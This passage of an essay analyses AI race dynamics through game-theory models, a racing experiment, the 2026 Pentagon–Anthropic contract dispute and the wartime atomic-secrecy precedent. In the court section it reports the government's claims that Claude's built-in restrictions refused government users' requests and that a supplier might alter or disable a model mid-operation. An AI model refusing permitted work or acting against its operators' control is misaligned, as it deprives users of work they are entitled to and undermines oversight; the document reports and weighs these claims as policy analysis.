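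That sign has since disappeared, as the plans for Stargate show. But Levin and Maas also assumed that only a rich state could afford such an effort. Companies now spend on that scale, so government money would add less than Levin and Maas expected, and the jump in temptation may be smaller.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked what would help companies avoid a race to the bottom on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They identified five conditions that make a company more willing to cooperate:

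- It trusts the others to cooperate too.
- It expects to gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It would lose little if it cooperated and the others did not.
- It would gain little by taking advantage of the others' restraint.
- It expects to lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A military race would probably worsen most of these conditions, because secrecy reduces trust, losing to an enemy is worse than losing to a competitor, and state contracts reward whoever moves first. The last condition could improve, for the same reason that a lower *P* strengthens an agreement.

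Askell and colleagues were more hopeful than the model of a single race would suggest. They pointed out that cooperation is generally easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, and that AI may be a race to stay ahead without a finish line. Coming second can also have advantages, such as learning from the leader's mistakes. But they added that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single race.

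They also asked why drug companies, which also want to be first to market, do not abandon safety. They answered that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. Industries can also police themselves, but they do it better when a government backs them. The American nuclear industry's inspection body has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because the nuclear regulator can impose real penalties. Rivalry between AI developers is more dangerous where such penalties are weak, and a government in a hurry to beat China might weaken them further.

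### When holding back makes sense for a country

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the same choice for governments in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance *x*, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI or a war between great powers.

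A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected winnings. If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to do what the other does.

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The gain from racing is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The table shows one country's expected payoffs for a low and a high value of *c*:

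| Shared cost *c* | Both hold back | It accelerates alone | Both accelerate | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
| 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 |

In the second row, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than 60 per cent. This threshold is the gain from racing divided by *c*, or 24/40. If a military race made losing so much worse that *B* fell almost to 0, the threshold would rise to about 75 per cent.

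Much of the argument over whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore about how large *c* is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that it is one, partly because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. But agreeing that *c* is large would not be enough to prevent a race, because in every version of the RAND model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the need for countries to be able to check what their rivals are doing.

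They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance *q* that AGI arrives in each round. Until then, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI, which can be written as *R*, *T* and *P* again. A grim trigger keeps both at the baseline pace if

*c* + (*R* − *P*)(1 − *q*)/*q* > *q*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + (1 − *q*)(*T* − *P*).

With *c* = 10, the other values from the table's first row, and *R*, *T* and *P* at 3, 5 and 1, the agreement easily holds when AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round (28 against 6). At 50 per cent it fails (12 against 14). Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma over AGI itself could therefore cooperate for years and then stop as AGI becomes more likely to arrive soon, even if neither changes its mind about the dangers.

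### Newer models disagree about rivalry

After Amodei's first essay on pacing, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* whether companies that care only about profit could slow down without government help. They found that such companies could if the danger was high enough. In their model, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

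A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at the lower rate β as its rival's AI improves. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous racing is:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a shared slow pace.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other.
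- Above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace with safety is still stable, but racing all the time is not.

When α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At nine-tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint is possible at much lower levels of danger. Faster safety research makes cooperation easier because a firm gives up less by waiting for it.

Stronger rivalry can also help cooperation, unlike in the model of a single race. If β rises from 1 to 1.5, each firm suffers more from the other's progress, so the threat of a race becomes a harsher punishment. With a constant level of danger, this reduces the lower boundary from 0.5 to 0.25. A larger prize has the opposite effect, and raising α from 2 to 3 increases the lower boundary from 0.5 to 1. A government that pays developers to go faster therefore damages cooperation more than one that only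 makes them fear each other.

All this assumes that each firm can see what the other is doing. In the middle range, a firm gains by cheating if it can hide new models for long enough before release. With safety advancing at half speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would make restraint easier to sustain. They noted in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that Armstrong's model leaves this out.

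Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is gloomier about what companies will do by themselves. Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each laboratory wants the prize for arriving first, and each counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

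| Scenario | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A common rule on speed | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, no advantage in arriving first | 55 months | 12% |
| Two racing laboratories | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, speed twice as decisive | 14.6 months | 81% |

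Most of the danger in this table comes from the contest to be first. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model therefore shows what would explain such a race, not that one is happening. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest reproduces that race in the model.

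Gan also applied the model to the White House accord. Audits alone would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster, but they could make it safer. Requiring every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 per cent, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent, even though the laboratories would respond by racing harder. One company slowing down by itself would achieve much less than a common rule.

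Gan and Armstrong appear to disagree most sharply about openness, but they consider different kinds of it. In Armstrong's model, two evenly matched teams that know how good each other's AI is take no precautions at all, because the slightest gain in speed wins. In Gan's, laboratories can also copy each other's advances. If they immediately published everything they learned about making AI more capable, they would slow to the common pace, because extra effort could not put any of them ahead. Companies are unlikely to publish as much as Gan would like, and a government that feared China would probably forbid them to.

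The number of competitors also matters in the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed in building AGI. Mergers can reduce the danger in some circumstances, and so can a cautious public project, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's side of the argument.

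### How people behave in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people play a simplified version of the race. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback after winning. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

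The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played. Neither prediction held up. Players chose unsafe development about as often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent as at 60.

Their rivals' choices mattered more. In 2,888 choices by 338 people, players were considerably more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though this was less consistent across the statistical tests. The researchers looked for both effects only after their original predictions had failed, so other experiments need to confirm them.

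If the findings are right, they fit the repeated game better than the single race. People who respond to a rival's last move can keep each other cautious as well as reckless, and one developer's visible delay might encourage another to delay. But every pair in the experiment was competing, so the results cannot show how people would have played without a rival. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, and people might behave differently if their choice could also destroy their opponent.

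Language models are a poor substitute for human participants here, so simulations that use them are weak evidence about what companies or governments would do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same game and on versions with three to five players. The models had no common strategy, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and presenting the same game differently could change the models' choices.

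### What the models leave out

In most of these models, precautions only slow a developer down. In practice, as Amodei argues, caution can also attract staff and customers, and a developer may delay an AI model simply because its staff object. Askell and colleagues described companies that care only about profit as a kind of worst case, and did not think real companies were like that.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays this year without waiting for each other, which suggests that rivalry doesn't always stop developers from slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is high enough, a leading firm gains by slowing for a short time even if its rival keeps racing, because it avoids some risk and loses only part of its lead. Anthropic's six-week training delay is consistent with this model, but the company may also have given up very little by delaying.

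Cheating is also harder to define in practice than in a game-theory model. If two developers agree to wait before using new AI models for research, they may disagree about whether a small improvement counts as a new model. A grim trigger would then start a permanent race over a misunderstanding, so real agreements need some room for forgiveness.

Abraham and colleagues list other simplifications, including that both countries have the same information and see the risks in the same way. They also consider only two players. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise concentrates on the United States and China. Models of companies usually include several developers but no government that takes sides. Yet a defence ministry could reward one developer, threaten another and classify what both of them know. That would simultaneously change the temptation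 to break an agreement, how damaging a race would be and each developer's ability to see what the other is doing.

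## Whether military pressure divides developers or unites them

In early 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing a contract term and reached an agreement with OpenAI the same day. The dispute is the best recent evidence of how rival developers behave when a military customer makes a demand that one of them refuses. But it was about how the armed forces may use existing models, not about how fast companies should build new ones.

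AI companies had faced a similar choice before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested their company's work on Project Maven, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Other suppliers continued the work, and by 2026 the defence software company Palantir was running the Maven Smart System with Anthropic's Claude built in.

### The January strategy

On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense. He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant the alignment of AI systems or only agreement among officials.

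Hegseth used the phrase "AI arms race" in an instruction about system design. He wanted the military to be able to replace any component as quickly as companies release new ones. That ability would also give the Pentagon more power over its suppliers, since a company that refused a demand would know that a competitor's model could take its place.

He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract within 180 days, and wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release. Because the 30 days start at release, a developer could hold a model back from everyone without missing the deadline, but would miss it if it sold the model to businesses and wanted three more months to test it for military use.

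The strategy is about putting AI to military use, not about building AGI first. Hegseth preferred competition among small teams to central planning, and he did not propose a national project. He expected to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were already spending.

Three days later he presented the strategy at a SpaceX site in Texas. According to DefenseScoop, he said the United States had been running a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran a "wartime arms race". He also said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars", according to Air University, the US Air Force's education institution.

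### The two limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic had been a willing military supplier. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says the company was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adds that the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

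In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

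The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how to fight wars, within the law, and that a supplier should have no veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out more specific concerns in a four-page memo and later statements to the court:

- Anthropic wanted limits stricter than the law.
- It could alter the model's behaviour or try to disable it during a war, and the military could not see inside the "black box" well enough to be sure it hadn't.
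- At a meeting in December, its leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to either limit.
- It argued its case in the press while private talks continued.
- One of its executives questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation.

The operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Accounts of the conversation conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive took Anthropic's enquiry as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had raised no concerns with industry partners outside routine technical discussions. Amodei also told the Pentagon that the company did not object to its tools being used in the raid.

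Anthropic answered the technical concern by explaining that it could not alter or shut down a model already running on military systems, or see what users typed. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new version before approving it. The government's argument about the telephone calls is stronger, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company's permission, but the Pentagon could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier.

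Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute agrees that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

### From an ultimatum to two court rulings

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

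O'Brien (2026) reported that Amodei refused on 26 February, though Anthropic said it was not walking away from the talks. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The United States went to war with Iran the following day.

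Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review decisions under the newer law.

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures in late March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, violating its right to free speech, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, which Lin thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

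The D.C. Circuit was more deferential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April it refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was at war. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The following table compares the two rulings, using the account of the second in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026):

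| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, for national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage or other subversion | Also "manipulating" a product so as to deny its function |
| Need for a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
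| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, which matters to other developers. If Lin is right, a company could probably have refused the same term quietly and lost only the contract. On the majority's account, refusing the term was enough to prompt the Pentagon's action.

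Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the military cannot keep using an old version indefinitely. The court also cited the fact that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Katsas feared that such a model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

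Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover deceptive acts like sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

By early October the Pentagon had stated that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and had removed them from Maven. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because the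 court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other companies did

The Pentagon was already adopting models from Google and xAI before its break with Anthropic. According to IBTimes UK's *Musk Hosts Defense Secretary At SpaceX Days After $739M Contract* (2026), Hegseth announced in his January speech that Gemini and Grok would run on all Pentagon networks, classified and unclassified, that month. His remark to Amodei about other vendors suggests that neither company had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, but he was negotiating at the time and had reason to make Anthropic feel alone.

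Altman announced OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. According to The Intercept (2026), he said it included a ban on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's.

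OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. Both actions supported a competitor, but OpenAI did not make its own contract conditional on the government agreeing to either.

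Journalists doubted that the contract did what OpenAI claimed. The Intercept told readers not to expect any proof, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The disagreement is partly over how much protection existing law provides. In answers quoted by the blogger drew337494 in *Perfectly Transparent*, OpenAI said its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the limits would remain even if the government later relaxed those rules.

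This protects against future changes in the law, but Amodei was worried about gaps in the present law. An agency might, for example, be allowed to buy the location records of millions of people but have too few analysts to track them all. An AI model could do so without any change in the law. A contract that relied on today's rules would permit this unless it separately banned mass surveillance. OpenAI says it has such a ban, so the protection depends largely on its exact wording.

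Altman's wording on weapons differs from Anthropic's in a similar way. "Human responsibility" does not necessarily mean that a person approves each attack, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself.

In the same answers, OpenAI said that its staff would be "in the loop" and that technical safeguards would help enforce the limits. As described, this gives OpenAI more influence over the Pentagon's use of its models than Anthropic had, because Anthropic relied on contract terms it could not technically enforce. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but the arrangement is hard to reconcile with the idea that any continuing control by a supplier is an unacceptable risk.

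The dispute also damaged relations between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's", and complained that other developers had reduced or removed theirs. In an internal memo on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them "straight up lies".

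### Employees acted separately from their companies

On 13 March, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. They filed again on 22 April. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies warned that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood how AI might cause a catastrophe.

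These employees were defending a competitor even though their own employers stood to gain from its defeat. They had practical reasons. Researchers often change companies, and a government that punishes one company for calling a use of its model unsafe gives researchers everywhere a reason to keep quiet.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists 15 briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, from Thayer, in the main round of D.C. Circuit filings in April. Anthropic's supporters included former judges, retired military leaders, Catholic theologians and four technology trade associations. No rival developer filed under its own name. A trade association's brief lets companies object together without any one of them annoying a customer, but it does not show which members wanted to object.

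The companies' caution is understandable because they also sell to the government. By signing a brief, a company would risk the kind of designation it was complaining about, which is more serious than the managerial displeasure an employee risks. But employees had less effect on company policy than in 2018, when Google gave up the Maven work. Neither Google nor OpenAI publicly made its military business conditional on fairer treatment for Anthropic.

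### How far the pressure divided them

The case that military pressure divides developers rests on what the companies did with their contracts. Anthropic could have defended its limits much better if every capable supplier had insisted on them too. Hegseth knew they did not, and used this in the negotiations. Once OpenAI had signed, the Pentagon had less reason to compromise. At least one competitor gained business when an Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

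Punishment may have put more pressure on companies than the promise of new contracts. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. In the repeated game between developers, a threat like this lowers the payoff from keeping a restraint. Anthropic kept its two limits anyway, so even a very large expected loss does not always make a developer give in.

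There is some evidence for unity, though it is weaker. OpenAI apparently thought it needed to claim the same two limits, even though its customer wanted none beyond the law. This suggests that staff or the public would have objected if it had openly dropped them. OpenAI's request for common terms could also have led to a shared standard. But if those terms were weaker than Anthropic's, extending them to everyone would have put more pressure on Anthropic to accept them.

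Anthropic's limits were its own policy, and its rivals had never agreed to refuse contracts that lacked them, so OpenAI did not defect from a shared restraint. If developers had already made a mutual pledge on military use, the February deal would have been a much harder test of it. An agreement to refuse a customer could also have broken competition law.

### What the September statements add

Less than seven months after the break, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed pacing. Altman publicly agreed with Amodei, even though Amodei had criticized OpenAI harshly. OpenAI had also been holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The military dispute did not stop these companies from talking to each other or supporting the same position.

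The endorsements are weaker evidence than they seem. They came 16 days after Lin's ruling in favour of Anthropic and 13 days before the D.C. Circuit ruled against it, when resisting the Pentagon looked less legally risky than it does now. More importantly, no one had to give up a contract to agree with an essay, and the Pentagon had not threatened to punish companies that wanted to slow down.

Anthropic's relations with the government mixed conflict with cooperation. The National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. Four days after Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, Amodei signed the White House accord alongside the president. A government can apparently punish a developer over one contract and still want its cooperation elsewhere, which leaves some room for joint safety work.

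The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could nevertheless create a problem for pacing. The majority worried that Anthropic might prevent Claude from working as the military wanted, and stressed that the Pentagon needs new versions. If several developers agreed to withhold an upgrade from all customers until it passed a safety test, the Pentagon might argue that they were denying it the function of a product it relied on, and that their good intentions were irrelevant. No court has decided such a case, and withholding a new model is not obviously the same as manipulating an existing one. But according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic has told the court that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the full court leaves the ruling in place, a developer with large military contracts will have to consider that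 risk before joining an agreement to slow down.

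## What a military project did to cooperation among atomic scientists

The closest precedent for a military AGI project is the US Army's takeover of atomic bomb research in 1942. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, was about a contract, and the AI companies remained independent. Before the takeover, atomic scientists were used to publishing their findings. Rival laboratories tried twice to withhold dangerous results, failing in 1939 and succeeding in 1940. Britain and the United States then shared secrets, stopped, resumed and stopped again, depending largely on which country was ahead.

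### Why voluntary secrecy failed in 1939

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction was unworkable. He had also patented his ideas, so they suspected him of wanting money.

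In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists had split uranium atoms by hitting them with particles called neutrons. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and so might a bomb. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

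On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris. Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that he had wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately, and to publish nothing if splitting uranium released neutrons. He told Joliot-Curie he would cable if his colleagues agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Paris and mentioned his work on uranium, but not secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French group published its discovery that splitting uranium does release neutrons.

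Fermi and Szilard's group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked holding back the results but accepted a majority vote, and asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard and a colleague, Victor Weisskopf, finally cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts.

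Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science. His group expected nuclear power long before a bomb, and needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for that work. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, particularly one that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

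A misunderstanding made things worse. The French had read that an American laboratory had announced the crucial result in February, but the laboratory had found a different and harmless kind of neutron. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, instead blamed a letter in *Physical Review*. On either account, Joliot-Curie thought he was being asked to keep quiet about something the Americans were already publishing.

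The French narrowly published first and got the credit. Only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this experiment, but both believed that physicists everywhere were working on it, so each acted as though it had to trust dozens of rivals when it had only one. The French had never accepted Szilard's plan, so they broke no agreement by publishing. AI developers have similarly failed so far to agree on a limit on how fast they develop AI.

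Columbia then published too. On 22 April the French estimated that each split released three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to write to their governments, and both countries began official research.

### Why it worked a year later

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on uranium when war broke out in September 1939, but most American scientists kept publishing. The US government did not want to intervene. In April 1940, an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee suggested that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

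Szilard had already held back a paper on how to build a reactor. He then asked Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that it could be used in one. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep the finding secret. German scientists later mismeasured carbon's absorption, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. British researchers also thought carbon unpromising, so American secrecy may have misled a future ally as well as Germany.

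In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun asking journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. A committee would decide which were safe to print, and journals could publish the rest later with their original dates. Within a few weeks journals were printing almost nothing sensitive. The arrangement was still purely voluntary, and Smyth congratulated the scientists on it.

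The main change since 1939 was that Germany was conquering France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed censorship six months earlier but now felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Breit's plan was also easier to carry out because he needed only the editors of American journals to agree, whereas Szilard had needed every laboratory, including one in Paris.

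This success is weaker evidence for pacing than it may seem, because the physicists stopped publishing but kept working. They hid their results from a common enemy and gave up some public credit, but nobody had to fall behind. Their cooperation more closely resembles American AI companies sharing information to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models.

### Britain and the United States change places

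Britain led atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about a kilogram of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, rather than tons. That autumn a British mission took a large collection of military secrets to Washington and also described the nuclear research. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, calls this a rare example of unconditional sharing. Britain had good reason to share despite its lead, because it was fighting for survival and badly needed American help.

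Britain was less generous about sharing control. In October 1941 President Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, that their efforts might be "coordinated or even jointly conducted". Churchill replied coolly two months later. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned that whoever owned a plant for separating uranium could dictate terms to the world. However much he trusted his neighbour, Cherwell wrote, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Brown says in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British felt they were ahead in the science and did not recognise their economic weakness.

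The United States overtook Britain within months. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, it put far more money and people into the work than Britain could. When Churchill proposed an equal partnership in June 1942, Roosevelt was no longer interested, according to Lee. The following month, the British minister in charge warned that his country's early research was "a dwindling asset". In September, the US Army put General Leslie Groves, who disliked the British, in command of what became the Manhattan Project.

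James Conant, one of Roosevelt's chief scientific advisers, argued for restricting the exchange of atomic information with Britain in a letter of 14 December 1942. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2012) explains that he thought the only good reason to share a military secret was to help win the current war. Britain was not producing material for bombs, so he thought telling it how to do so would not help. He expected the British to be displeased and thought Canada might withhold heavy water, but he accepted both risks because secrets would be easier to keep. He and his colleague Vannevar Bush also suspected Britain of wanting a commercial advantage after the war.

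Roosevelt agreed that month to share only what Britain could use during the war, even if this delayed the American project. The United States stopped sharing information about plutonium, bomb design and several other subjects. The British responded by not sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. In February 1943 Churchill complained in a telegram, now among the *Hopkins Papers* (1943), that the US War Department was asking about British experiments while refusing to say anything about its own.

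This was partly defection, since the two leaders had promised each other a full exchange, and partly a government forbidding its scientists to share. The Americans kept more of their secrets and had a stronger position after the war. They could do without British help because they were now ahead, while Britain had no good alternative. Its officials estimated that building a bomb alone would take about 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that it would probably come too late for the war in Europe.

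### The bargain at Quebec

Churchill bypassed the American officials and appealed to Roosevelt. On 26 May 1943 he telegraphed London that Roosevelt had agreed to resume the exchange, on the understanding that the weapon would be ready for use in the war (Churchill 1943). But Roosevelt didn't tell Bush, and nothing changed for weeks. The two leaders signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August. Lee says Churchill accepted an American commander for the Normandy landings in return. By then, Bush and Conant had also decided that a few British scientists would be useful.

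In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the United States and Britain agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or give information to third parties without each other's consent. The American president would decide Britain's share of any commercial benefits after the war. Scientists working on the same parts of the project would have a "full and effective interchange" of research, but the two countries would make "ad hoc arrangements" for sharing information about the large plants that made uranium and plutonium.

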